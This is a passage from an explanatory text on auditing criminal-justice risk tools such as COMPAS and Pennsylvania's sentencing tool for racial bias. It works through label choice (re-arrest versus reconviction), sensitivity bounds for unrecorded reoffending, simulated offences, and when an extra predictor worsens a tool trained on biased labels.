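Several differences in coding could contribute. The risk tool excludes people whose most serious offence was driving under the influence, but the students included them. The Commission counts some diversions as convictions, which raises the rate. To decide whether a new conviction fell within the window, the students used the date of the crime, while the Commission used the date of the arrest. The students' records also ended in December 2019, so if they kept people sentenced after 2016, those people had less than three years to be convicted again.

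The results by race differed as well. The students tested a proposed replacement set of four categories (0, Low, Medium and High). Reconviction rates rose clearly from 0 to Low to Medium among white people, but did not rise meaningfully from Low to Medium among Black people. An auditor using these categories would conclude that they separate white people by risk better than they separate Black people.

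Chen and colleagues warn that age or differences in the likelihood of arrest may have confounded the result for Black people. Differences in arrest can affect reconviction as well as re-arrest. If police arrest Black people with short records almost as readily as those with longer ones, courts will convict the two groups at similar rates even if their reoffending differs. Age is also a plausible explanation, because the Black people in the data were younger on average, and neither the old nor the new categories predicted reconviction among people aged 18 to 24.

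Narrower labels give much lower rates. Among people convicted of a violent crime, 11.4% had a new conviction of any kind, but fewer than 3% were convicted of another violent crime. The students' definition of violence is stricter than the Commission's category of crimes against a person, which may be one reason their figure is lower than the Commission's 5%.

### Separating the label from everything else

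At first glance, the audits seem to show that using re-arrest as the label makes tools look biased against Black people, while using reconviction does not.

| Tool or score | Label | Result by race |
|---|---|---|
| Post Conviction Risk Assessment | New arrest | A given score has about the same meaning for Black and white people |
| PATTERN, general scales | New arrest or return to federal prison | Overpredicts for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people |
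| Pennsylvania sentencing tool | Reconviction | Moderately underestimates Black people's risk |
| Pennsylvania's proposed record categories | Reconviction | Separate risk levels better among white people |

The tools in the first two rows are both federal, and both audits rely largely on arrests, but one audit found little racial difference in what a score means and the other found overprediction. The tools use different inputs, and one covers people under supervision while the other covers people leaving prison. If such differences can change the result when the label stays nearly the same, the contrast between PATTERN and the Pennsylvania tool cannot be attributed to the label.

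To isolate the effect of the label, an auditor has to score the same people with the same tool and threshold, then code each person's outcome under both labels. Pennsylvania came close, with arrest and conviction data for one cohort, but it also rebuilt the tool between versions. The April 2018 proposal had nine general scales, one for each level or group of levels of offence seriousness, and the 2019 proposal had one. A difference in accuracy between those versions could therefore come from the change of label or the change to the tool. Testing the final tool against both labels, and publishing the counts by race, would separate the two effects.

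The national figures for people released from prison in 2008 give some idea of what to expect, because they cover both labels for nearly the same group. The first row below is the share of people with a new conviction after two years divided by the share with a new arrest, which approximates k. The second row is for a hypothetical tool whose PPV on R is 60% in every group, assuming that k does not depend on the score.

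| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions per arrest (k) | 66% | 69% | 62% |
| PPV on C, if PPV on R is 60% | 40% | 41% | 37% |

Changing the label would create a gap of one to two points between Black and white people, with Black people's risk underestimated. The gap between Black and Hispanic people would be nearly four points. These figures are averages over more than twenty states, which can hide much larger local differences. They also describe people leaving prison, who are not typical of everyone a court sentences. Still, a difference in k of this size could cause a tool with no racial gap on R to slightly underestimate Black people's risk on C. Without Pennsylvania's own counts, this remains a possible explanation for at least part of what the Commission found.

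## Testing a finding against offences that no record shows

Every audit in the previous section compared scores with arrests or convictions, so none of them could count reoffenders whom police never caught. An auditor can't identify these people from the data, but can use a sensitivity analysis to calculate how many there would have to be, and with what scores, to overturn a finding. The earlier formulas give a single answer because they assume a constant arrest probability, which means that police miss flagged and unflagged reoffenders equally often. A sensitivity analysis drops that assumption and gives a range of answers.

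### Supposing a number of hidden recidivists

In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato and colleagues start from the two-by-two table of an ordinary re-arrest audit. They suppose that a share α of white defendants are hidden recidivists, who reoffended but were not re-arrested. This share is the sum of α₁, those the tool flagged, and α₀, those it did not, both measured as shares of all white defendants. To keep the algebra short, they also assume that police never arrest anyone who has not reoffended and that the labels of Black defendants are all correct, though they describe both assumptions as implausible.

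Let TP and FP be the shares of white defendants whom the tool flagged with and without a new arrest, and let FN and TN be the shares it did not flag with and without one. Moving the hidden recidivists to label 1 gives

FPR on O = (FP − α₁) / (FP + TN − α)

FNR on O = (FN + α₀) / (FN + TP + α)

PPV on O = (TP + α₁) / (TP + FP).

The auditor can choose a value of α but does not know how it divides into α₀ and α₁. The two extreme cases, in which the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists or none of them, give the bounds:

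- FPR is between (FP − α) / (FP + TN − α) and FP / (FP + TN − α).
- FNR is between FN / (FN + TP + α) and (FN + α) / (FN + TP + α).
- PPV is between TP / (TP + FP) and (TP + α) / (TP + FP).

These hold if α is no larger than FP or TN, since the tool cannot have flagged more hidden recidivists than there are flagged people without an arrest.

Fogliato and colleagues used the method to test whether the disparities in COMPAS would disappear if Black and white defendants reoffended at the same rate. In ProPublica's file, the re-arrest rate is 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal reoffending rates require an α of 0.12, or about 295 of the 2,454 white defendants. The table applies the formulas to ProPublica's counts.

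| | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, on R | 23.5% | 47.7% | 59.1% |
| White, 295 hidden recidivists, none flagged | 29.3% | 60.0% | 59.1% |
| White, 295 hidden recidivists, 118 flagged | 19.4% | 50.6% | 73.0% |
| White, 295 hidden recidivists, all flagged | 4.5% | 36.6% | 93.7% |
| Black defendants, on R | 44.8% | 28.0% | 63.0% |

White defendants have the lower FPR and the higher FNR in every row. The paper suggests in one place that some division of the hidden recidivists would equalise each measure, and in another that FPR and FNR cannot be equalised. The counts support the second statement. Only PPV can be equal, and it is if COMPAS flagged about 33 of the 295 hidden recidivists. If it flagged more, flagged white defendants reoffended more often than flagged Black defendants, and Northpointe's defence of COMPAS fails for reoffending, though it roughly holds for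 re-arrest.

For most divisions, the disparities are larger than the ones ProPublica reported. The FPR gap grows if COMPAS flagged more than 23.5% of the hidden recidivists, the white FPR on R. The FNR gap grows if it flagged fewer than 52.3% of them, the share it flagged among white defendants with a new arrest. Between those two figures both gaps grow, and no division shrinks both.

The rival assumptions in the section on error rates give the same two figures. If hidden recidivists have the same scores as the reoffenders police caught, COMPAS flagged 52.3% of them. If they have the same scores as everyone else with label 0, it flagged 23.5%. The true share is probably between these figures, and in that range neither gap can be smaller than the recorded one. This is a good reason to doubt that unequal re-arrest rates fully explain the disparity in COMPAS's errors.

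Larger values of α do not overturn the finding of unequal error rates either. For the white FPR to match the Black rate, about 29% of white defendants would have to be hidden recidivists, and COMPAS could not have flagged any of them. No value of α equalises the FNRs. Even if all 349 flagged white defendants with no new arrest had reoffended, the white FNR would be 35%, still above the Black rate of 28%.

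These conclusions assume that Black defendants' labels are correct. The formulas apply to each group separately, so an auditor can drop this assumption by choosing a second α for Black defendants. If the white labels were correct and 502 Black defendants (14%) were hidden recidivists, all of them flagged, the FPRs would be equal. This case is extreme, but it shows that the direction of ProPublica's finding holds only if police do not miss many more Black reoffenders than white ones. The error in ProPublica's file matters much less. In the corrected file, the re-arrest rates are 43% for Black defendants and 30% for white defendants, so α would have to be about 0.13 for the two groups to have reoffended at the same rate.

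AUC depends on the exact scores of the hidden recidivists, so its bounds are wider. For white defendants, AUC is about 0.69 when measured on R. Once the hidden recidivists are counted, it could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76 if α is 0.05, and from 0.51 (barely better than chance) to 0.84 if α is 0.12.

Fogliato and colleagues also tested two methods that adjust a tool until it misses the same share of recidivists in each group. They compared these with COMPAS at a higher threshold and an ordinary statistical model, setting all four to flag about 30% of defendants. No arrangement of hidden recidivists gave the two unadjusted tools equal error rates at any α up to 0.2, but equal rates were possible for the two adjusted tools once α passed 0.08. An adjustment made with arrest data can therefore still hold after a correction for unrecorded offences, but this is not guaranteed.

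### How few people can change a calibration result

Flores and colleagues defended COMPAS with a regression in which race did not significantly improve the prediction of re-arrest once the score was included. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the smallest α that would reverse this result. At an α of 0.04, COMPAS failed the test for some distributions of the hidden recidivists across the scores, and at 0.07 it appeared to fail for all of them.

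These figures are easier to judge as arrest probabilities. If 7% of white defendants are hidden recidivists, police missed about 15% of white reoffenders while catching every Black one. An α of 0.04 means they missed about 9% of white reoffenders, and the 0.12 that equalises offending means they missed 23%. Gaps of this size are believable for a label made up largely of drug arrests, but much less so for violence, where the incident data suggest that police arrest a smaller share of Black offenders than of white ones.

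A stricter test compares the groups at each of the ten COMPAS scores separately. COMPAS passed this test on R, with a p-value of 0.49. It would have failed if 20 white defendants, less than 1% of the group, were hidden recidivists and all had a score of 8. Twenty are enough because the white and Black re-arrest rates were already furthest apart at that score. When the researchers limited hidden recidivists to about a tenth of the known white recidivists at any score, the number needed for COMPAS to fail rose only to 30, spread over scores 6, 7 and 8.

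Both numbers are for a worst case, in which undetected offending is distributed in the way that most undermines the finding. A tool can also fail a significance test even if its bias is small. But the result means that passing this test on R is weak evidence that a tool is calibrated for reoffending.

The same method can also work in reverse, to find the smallest amount of unrecorded offending that would explain a bias found in an audit. Fogliato and colleagues did this with data on people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. They did not have the sentencing commission's tool, so they built their own from the commission's data, with re-arrest as the label. Their tool was clearly miscalibrated by race.

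The paper describes this miscalibration as an overestimate of risk for white people in one passage and as an underestimate in another. Only an overestimate fits the calculation, because adding hidden white recidivists raises the white rate of reoffending. That can close the gap only if white people were re-arrested less often than Black people with the same scores.

Removing the miscalibration required at least 1,001 hidden recidivists, about 3% of the white people in the data. Adding them to the 13,552 white people who had a new arrest gives 14,553 reoffenders, of whom police would have missed 6.9%. Of the 1,001, 879 would need scores in the upper half of the scale. With an α much above 0.13, the tool would instead underestimate white people's risk.

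A gap of 6.9% in the chance of arrest is small compared with many of the gaps in the section on re-arrest, so this finding of bias is fragile. The obvious correction is to lower white people's scores or raise Black people's, which would widen the difference in how courts treat the two groups. If the miscalibration came from policing, this correction would also make the tool worse at predicting offences.

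### Choosing where the hidden recidivists are

The bounds reach their extremes when the tool flagged all of the hidden recidivists or none of them, which is unlikely in practice. In simulations by Fogliato and colleagues, the chance of escaping arrest either rose or fell steadily with a person's risk of reoffending, and in both cases the hidden recidivists were spread across the scores. An auditor can therefore report the full bounds alongside a narrower range based on a stated assumption, for example that the tool flagged between a quarter and a half of the hidden recidivists.

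The method can also start from convictions. It assumes that everyone labelled 1 reoffended, which is safer for C than for R because courts convict fewer innocent people than police arrest. But C misses many more reoffenders, so the auditor has to guess at more of them. In Group 1 from the section on error rates, police re-arrested 500 of 1,000 people and courts convicted 250. If 550 people reoffended, then under this assumption R misses 50 of them and C misses 300.

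| Starting label | Hidden recidivists | Range of FPR on O |
|---|---|---|
| R | 50 | 33% to 44% |
| C | 300 | 17% to 83% |

The second range is too wide to be useful. An auditor with both arrest and conviction records can narrow it, because 250 of the people with C = 0 have a new arrest and the file shows which of them the tool flagged. If the auditor estimates from prosecutors' notes that nine in ten of those 250 had offended, that leaves only about 75 hidden recidivists for whom the auditor has to assume whether the tool flagged them.

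### Adding simulated offences to real records

Zilka and colleagues used surveys to estimate how many offences were missing from the records of one Texas county, and then assigned simulated offences to the people in those records.

The researchers sampled 10,000 people from Harris County court records for 1992 to 2012 and calculated four risk scores for each. Two came from the Public Safety Assessment, which has separate scales for any new arrest and for a new violent arrest. The others came from the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument and a British tool, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. The researchers matched Black and white people of the same sex and age band who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence. Black people's scores were higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

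They then estimated the missing offences for each combination of age, sex, race and type of crime:

unrecorded offences = λ × (arrests / arrest rate) − arrests.

The arrest rates came from the federal drug survey and the national victim survey. The factor λ is the share of all offences that people with an arrest record committed. For example, 1,000 arrests at an arrest rate of 5% imply 20,000 offences. If λ is 1, people with an arrest record committed all of them, and 19,000 of their offences are unrecorded. If λ is 0.3, they committed 6,000, of which 5,000 are unrecorded. The researchers distributed the unrecorded offences at random within each group, giving more to people with more arrests for that type of crime. They then matched people again, this time on arrests and simulated offences combined.

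| Average score gap, Black minus white | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated offences |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The largest gap, 10.7 points, is about half a point on the Virginia tool's scale of 0 to 5.

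To see why the increase occurs, suppose police arrest Black men for one in five of their drug offences and white men for one in ten. If a Black man and a white man have each committed 20 offences, the Black man will have about four arrests and the white man about two. A tool that counts arrests gives the Black man the higher score. Matching on arrests hides this disparity because it pairs him with a white man who also has four arrests but has committed about 40 offences.

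Some increase was therefore almost certain once the surveys showed higher arrest rates for Black men. The simulation adds an estimate of its size. The increase was largest for the men in the sample. On the scale for any arrest, the gap grew by 7 to 8 points among men, about 4 points among women aged 30 or over, and 2 points among younger women, though this last estimate is uncertain.

Zilka and colleagues compared scores, not error rates. Their simulation has no follow-up window or outcome label, so it cannot show how many Black people a tool wrongly flags or whether the tool is calibrated. An auditor who uses the score gap to make a claim about prediction has to assume that people of the same age and sex who have offended equally often are equally likely to reoffend. This assumption is reasonable on average. If it holds, the tools overstate Black people's risk of reoffending relative to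 white people's. An audit on R could easily miss this because the same difference in policing also raises Black people's re-arrest rates.

The size of the gap also depends on several other assumptions. The researchers applied national arrest rates to one county. They counted each survey respondent who reported drug use in the past year once, however often that person used drugs, so a simulated drug offence is closer to a year of use than to a single occasion. The Harris County file contains court cases, so arrests that never reached court are missing. For the main results, the researchers also set λ to 1, which assigns every estimated offence to someone with an arrest record, although many drug users have none.

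The gap between Black and white people stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed these choices. They tried values of λ from 0.3 to 1, varied how strongly past arrests attracted simulated offences, and changed the number of years over which an old arrest counted. Estimating λ from the data made the gap slightly smaller.

They tested the arrest rates in only one direction, multiplying Black people's rates by two, three and five. The largest multiple roughly doubled most of the gaps. They did not try lower rates because they reasoned that a smaller disparity would not increase the harm. But testing the lower rates for robbery and assault that the incident data suggest would have shown how far the result depends on drug offences. The smaller gap on the violent scale suggests that it depends on them quite heavily.

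The results for Hispanic people are not reliable. Their scores were 0.3 to 1.2 points higher than those of non-Hispanic white people after matching on arrests, and 0.2 to 0.9 points higher after the simulation. But the victim survey included too few Hispanic people to estimate their arrest rates, so the researchers used white people's rates for all offences except drugs and drink-driving. Hispanic ethnicity in the file was also inferred from surnames. The results changed a great deal with λ and the other settings, unlike those for Black people, and the published figures happen to use the value of λ that gives the smallest gap.

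An auditor could build a similar simulation from convictions by dividing the number of convictions by the arrest rate times k. Errors in either probability would then affect the number of simulated offences.

### Gaps between similar people

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also compared similar people, but without estimating unrecorded offences. They used three methods to make Black people in the COMPAS data comparable with everyone else. One method gives more weight to people whose characteristics are rare in their group, another discards people who have no close match, and the third uses a large collection of decision trees. They report that Black people's risk scores were 12% to 19% higher than those of similar people. Later in the article, they describe the same figures as a gap in recidivism rates and treat them as a strong indication that the data reflect biased arrests.

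The figures cannot support that conclusion because the outcome in the calculation is the COMPAS score, which existed before the follow-up window began. An auditor could replace every re-arrest in the file with a reconviction, or with a perfect record of offending, and the estimate would not change, so it contains no information about label bias.

The comparison might still reveal bias in the records from which COMPAS calculates its scores, but only if the people compared had similar records. The article says that it controls for criminal history, but it lists no criminal history variables. If Black defendants had more previous arrests, some of the gap reflects those arrests. The listed variables also include the recommended level of supervision, which presumably depends on the score, and controlling for that would make the gap look smaller than it is.

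Even the size of the gap is unclear. The estimates run from 0.124 to 0.190, which would mean a gap of 12 to 19 percentage points in the chance of a high score if they refer to the yes-or-no version of the score, but less than a fifth of a point if they refer to the 1-to-10 version.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also cite an earlier estimate that judges detained Black defendants before trial about 11% more often than similar white defendants. They see the similar size of the two gaps as support for their interpretation. But the two figures measure different things, scores and judges' decisions, and could be close without having a common cause.

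A gap in re-arrest between similar people would be more relevant, but it could still come from policing, offending or both, as could the overall gap in Broward County. The absence of a gap would not be reassuring either, because Zilka and colleagues found only small differences between people with similar arrest records, but much larger ones once they allowed for the offences missing from those records. Whether or not a gap appears, the auditor needs a measure of offending that does not come from the police.

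The article mainly argues that making a tool fairer need not make it less accurate about crime, because the tool only gets worse at predicting biased arrests. The article's own counts allow a rough test of this claim. The researchers trained an ordinary model and a second model that had to flag Black people and others at about the same rate. Of 621 Black people, the ordinary model flagged 218 and the second model flagged 14. Accuracy on R fell from 73% to 59%.

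Suppose that the second model only removed flags and added none. It removed them from 204 people, of whom 143 had a new arrest and 61 did not. To be as accurate as the first model about reoffending, it needs at least half of the 204 not to have reoffended. At least 41 of the 143 people with a new arrest would then have to be innocent of any new offence, and more than 41 if any of the other 61 had reoffended without being arrested. Unequal detection therefore cannot support the argument for this group. The argument would require a wrongful arrest rate of nearly 30% among the 143, for which the article offers no direct evidence.

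### When an extra predictor makes a tool worse

Hidden offences also affect which inputs a tool should use. Adding information can make a tool trained on arrests worse, although developers usually assume it can only help because a model can ignore whatever is useless. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* identifies when added information does harm.

Two hypothetical men have three past arrests each. One offence in five leads to an arrest in the first man's neighbourhood and one in ten in the second's, so their records suggest about 15 and 30 past offences. People's habits tend to drift towards the average, so over the next period of the same length the men might commit 20 and 25 offences. The first man could then expect four arrests and the second two or three.

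A tool that uses only past arrests gives the two men the same score. If the developer adds the neighbourhood, the tool gives the first man the higher score because he is more likely to be re-arrested, although he will offend less.

The paper's theorem states the general condition. Compare a simple tool with a fuller one that has an extra predictor, and train both on R. Among people whom the simple tool cannot tell apart, let V be the average variance of the fuller tool's scores, and let C* be the average covariance between those scores and actual reoffending. The change in mean squared error on O from adding the predictor is

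V − 2C*.

If R were a perfect record of offending, C* would equal V and the error would fall by V. With a biased label, the extra predictor reduces the error only if C* is more than half of V, meaning that more than half of what it contributes to predicting arrests must carry over to offending. If the predictor is related to arrest and offending in opposite directions, as in the example, C* is negative and the fuller tool is certain to be worse.

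This problem arises when the predictor affects the chance of arrest. Random errors in the label do not cause it. If police miss the same share of reoffenders everywhere, C* is larger than V and the extra information still helps.

The researchers tested the idea on 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. Their simple model used age and the number of past arrests, and the fuller one added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The file had no record of actual offending, so they simulated it, giving each person a probability of reoffending of

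1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = −1 − age/100 + (past arrests)/2 + ρZ.

Z is 1 for a heavily policed district and 0 otherwise, and ρ is the assumed link between the district and offending. For a 30-year-old with two past arrests, the probability of offending is 43% outside such a district. Inside one, it is 31% if ρ is −0.5 and 55% if ρ is 0.5. The simple model had a higher AUC on simulated offending than the fuller model when ρ was negative, but a lower one when ρ was sufficiently positive.

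Arrest records do not reveal the true value of ρ, so the test shows what would follow from each assumed value, but not which value is right. Health care provides stronger evidence that the pattern occurs in practice, as the true outcome is easier to observe there. The second test in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* compares two models trained to predict medical costs, although hospitals want to find the patients with the greatest medical needs. One model uses 150 predictors, including past costs and demographics, and the other uses only the 128 that describe current health. The smaller model found more patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, whatever the number of places available. It also enrolled more Black patients.

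A predictor such as neighbourhood affects where the hidden recidivists are likely to be. A tool that raises scores wherever police make more arrests will leave many reoffenders in lightly policed areas unflagged. It may then flag a much smaller share of the hidden recidivists than of those police caught, which would make the true FNR correspondingly higher than the FNR on R. If an auditor can recalculate the scores without the predictor, it is worth comparing the two versions under several assumptions about offending, including some in which the predictor is unrelated to offending.
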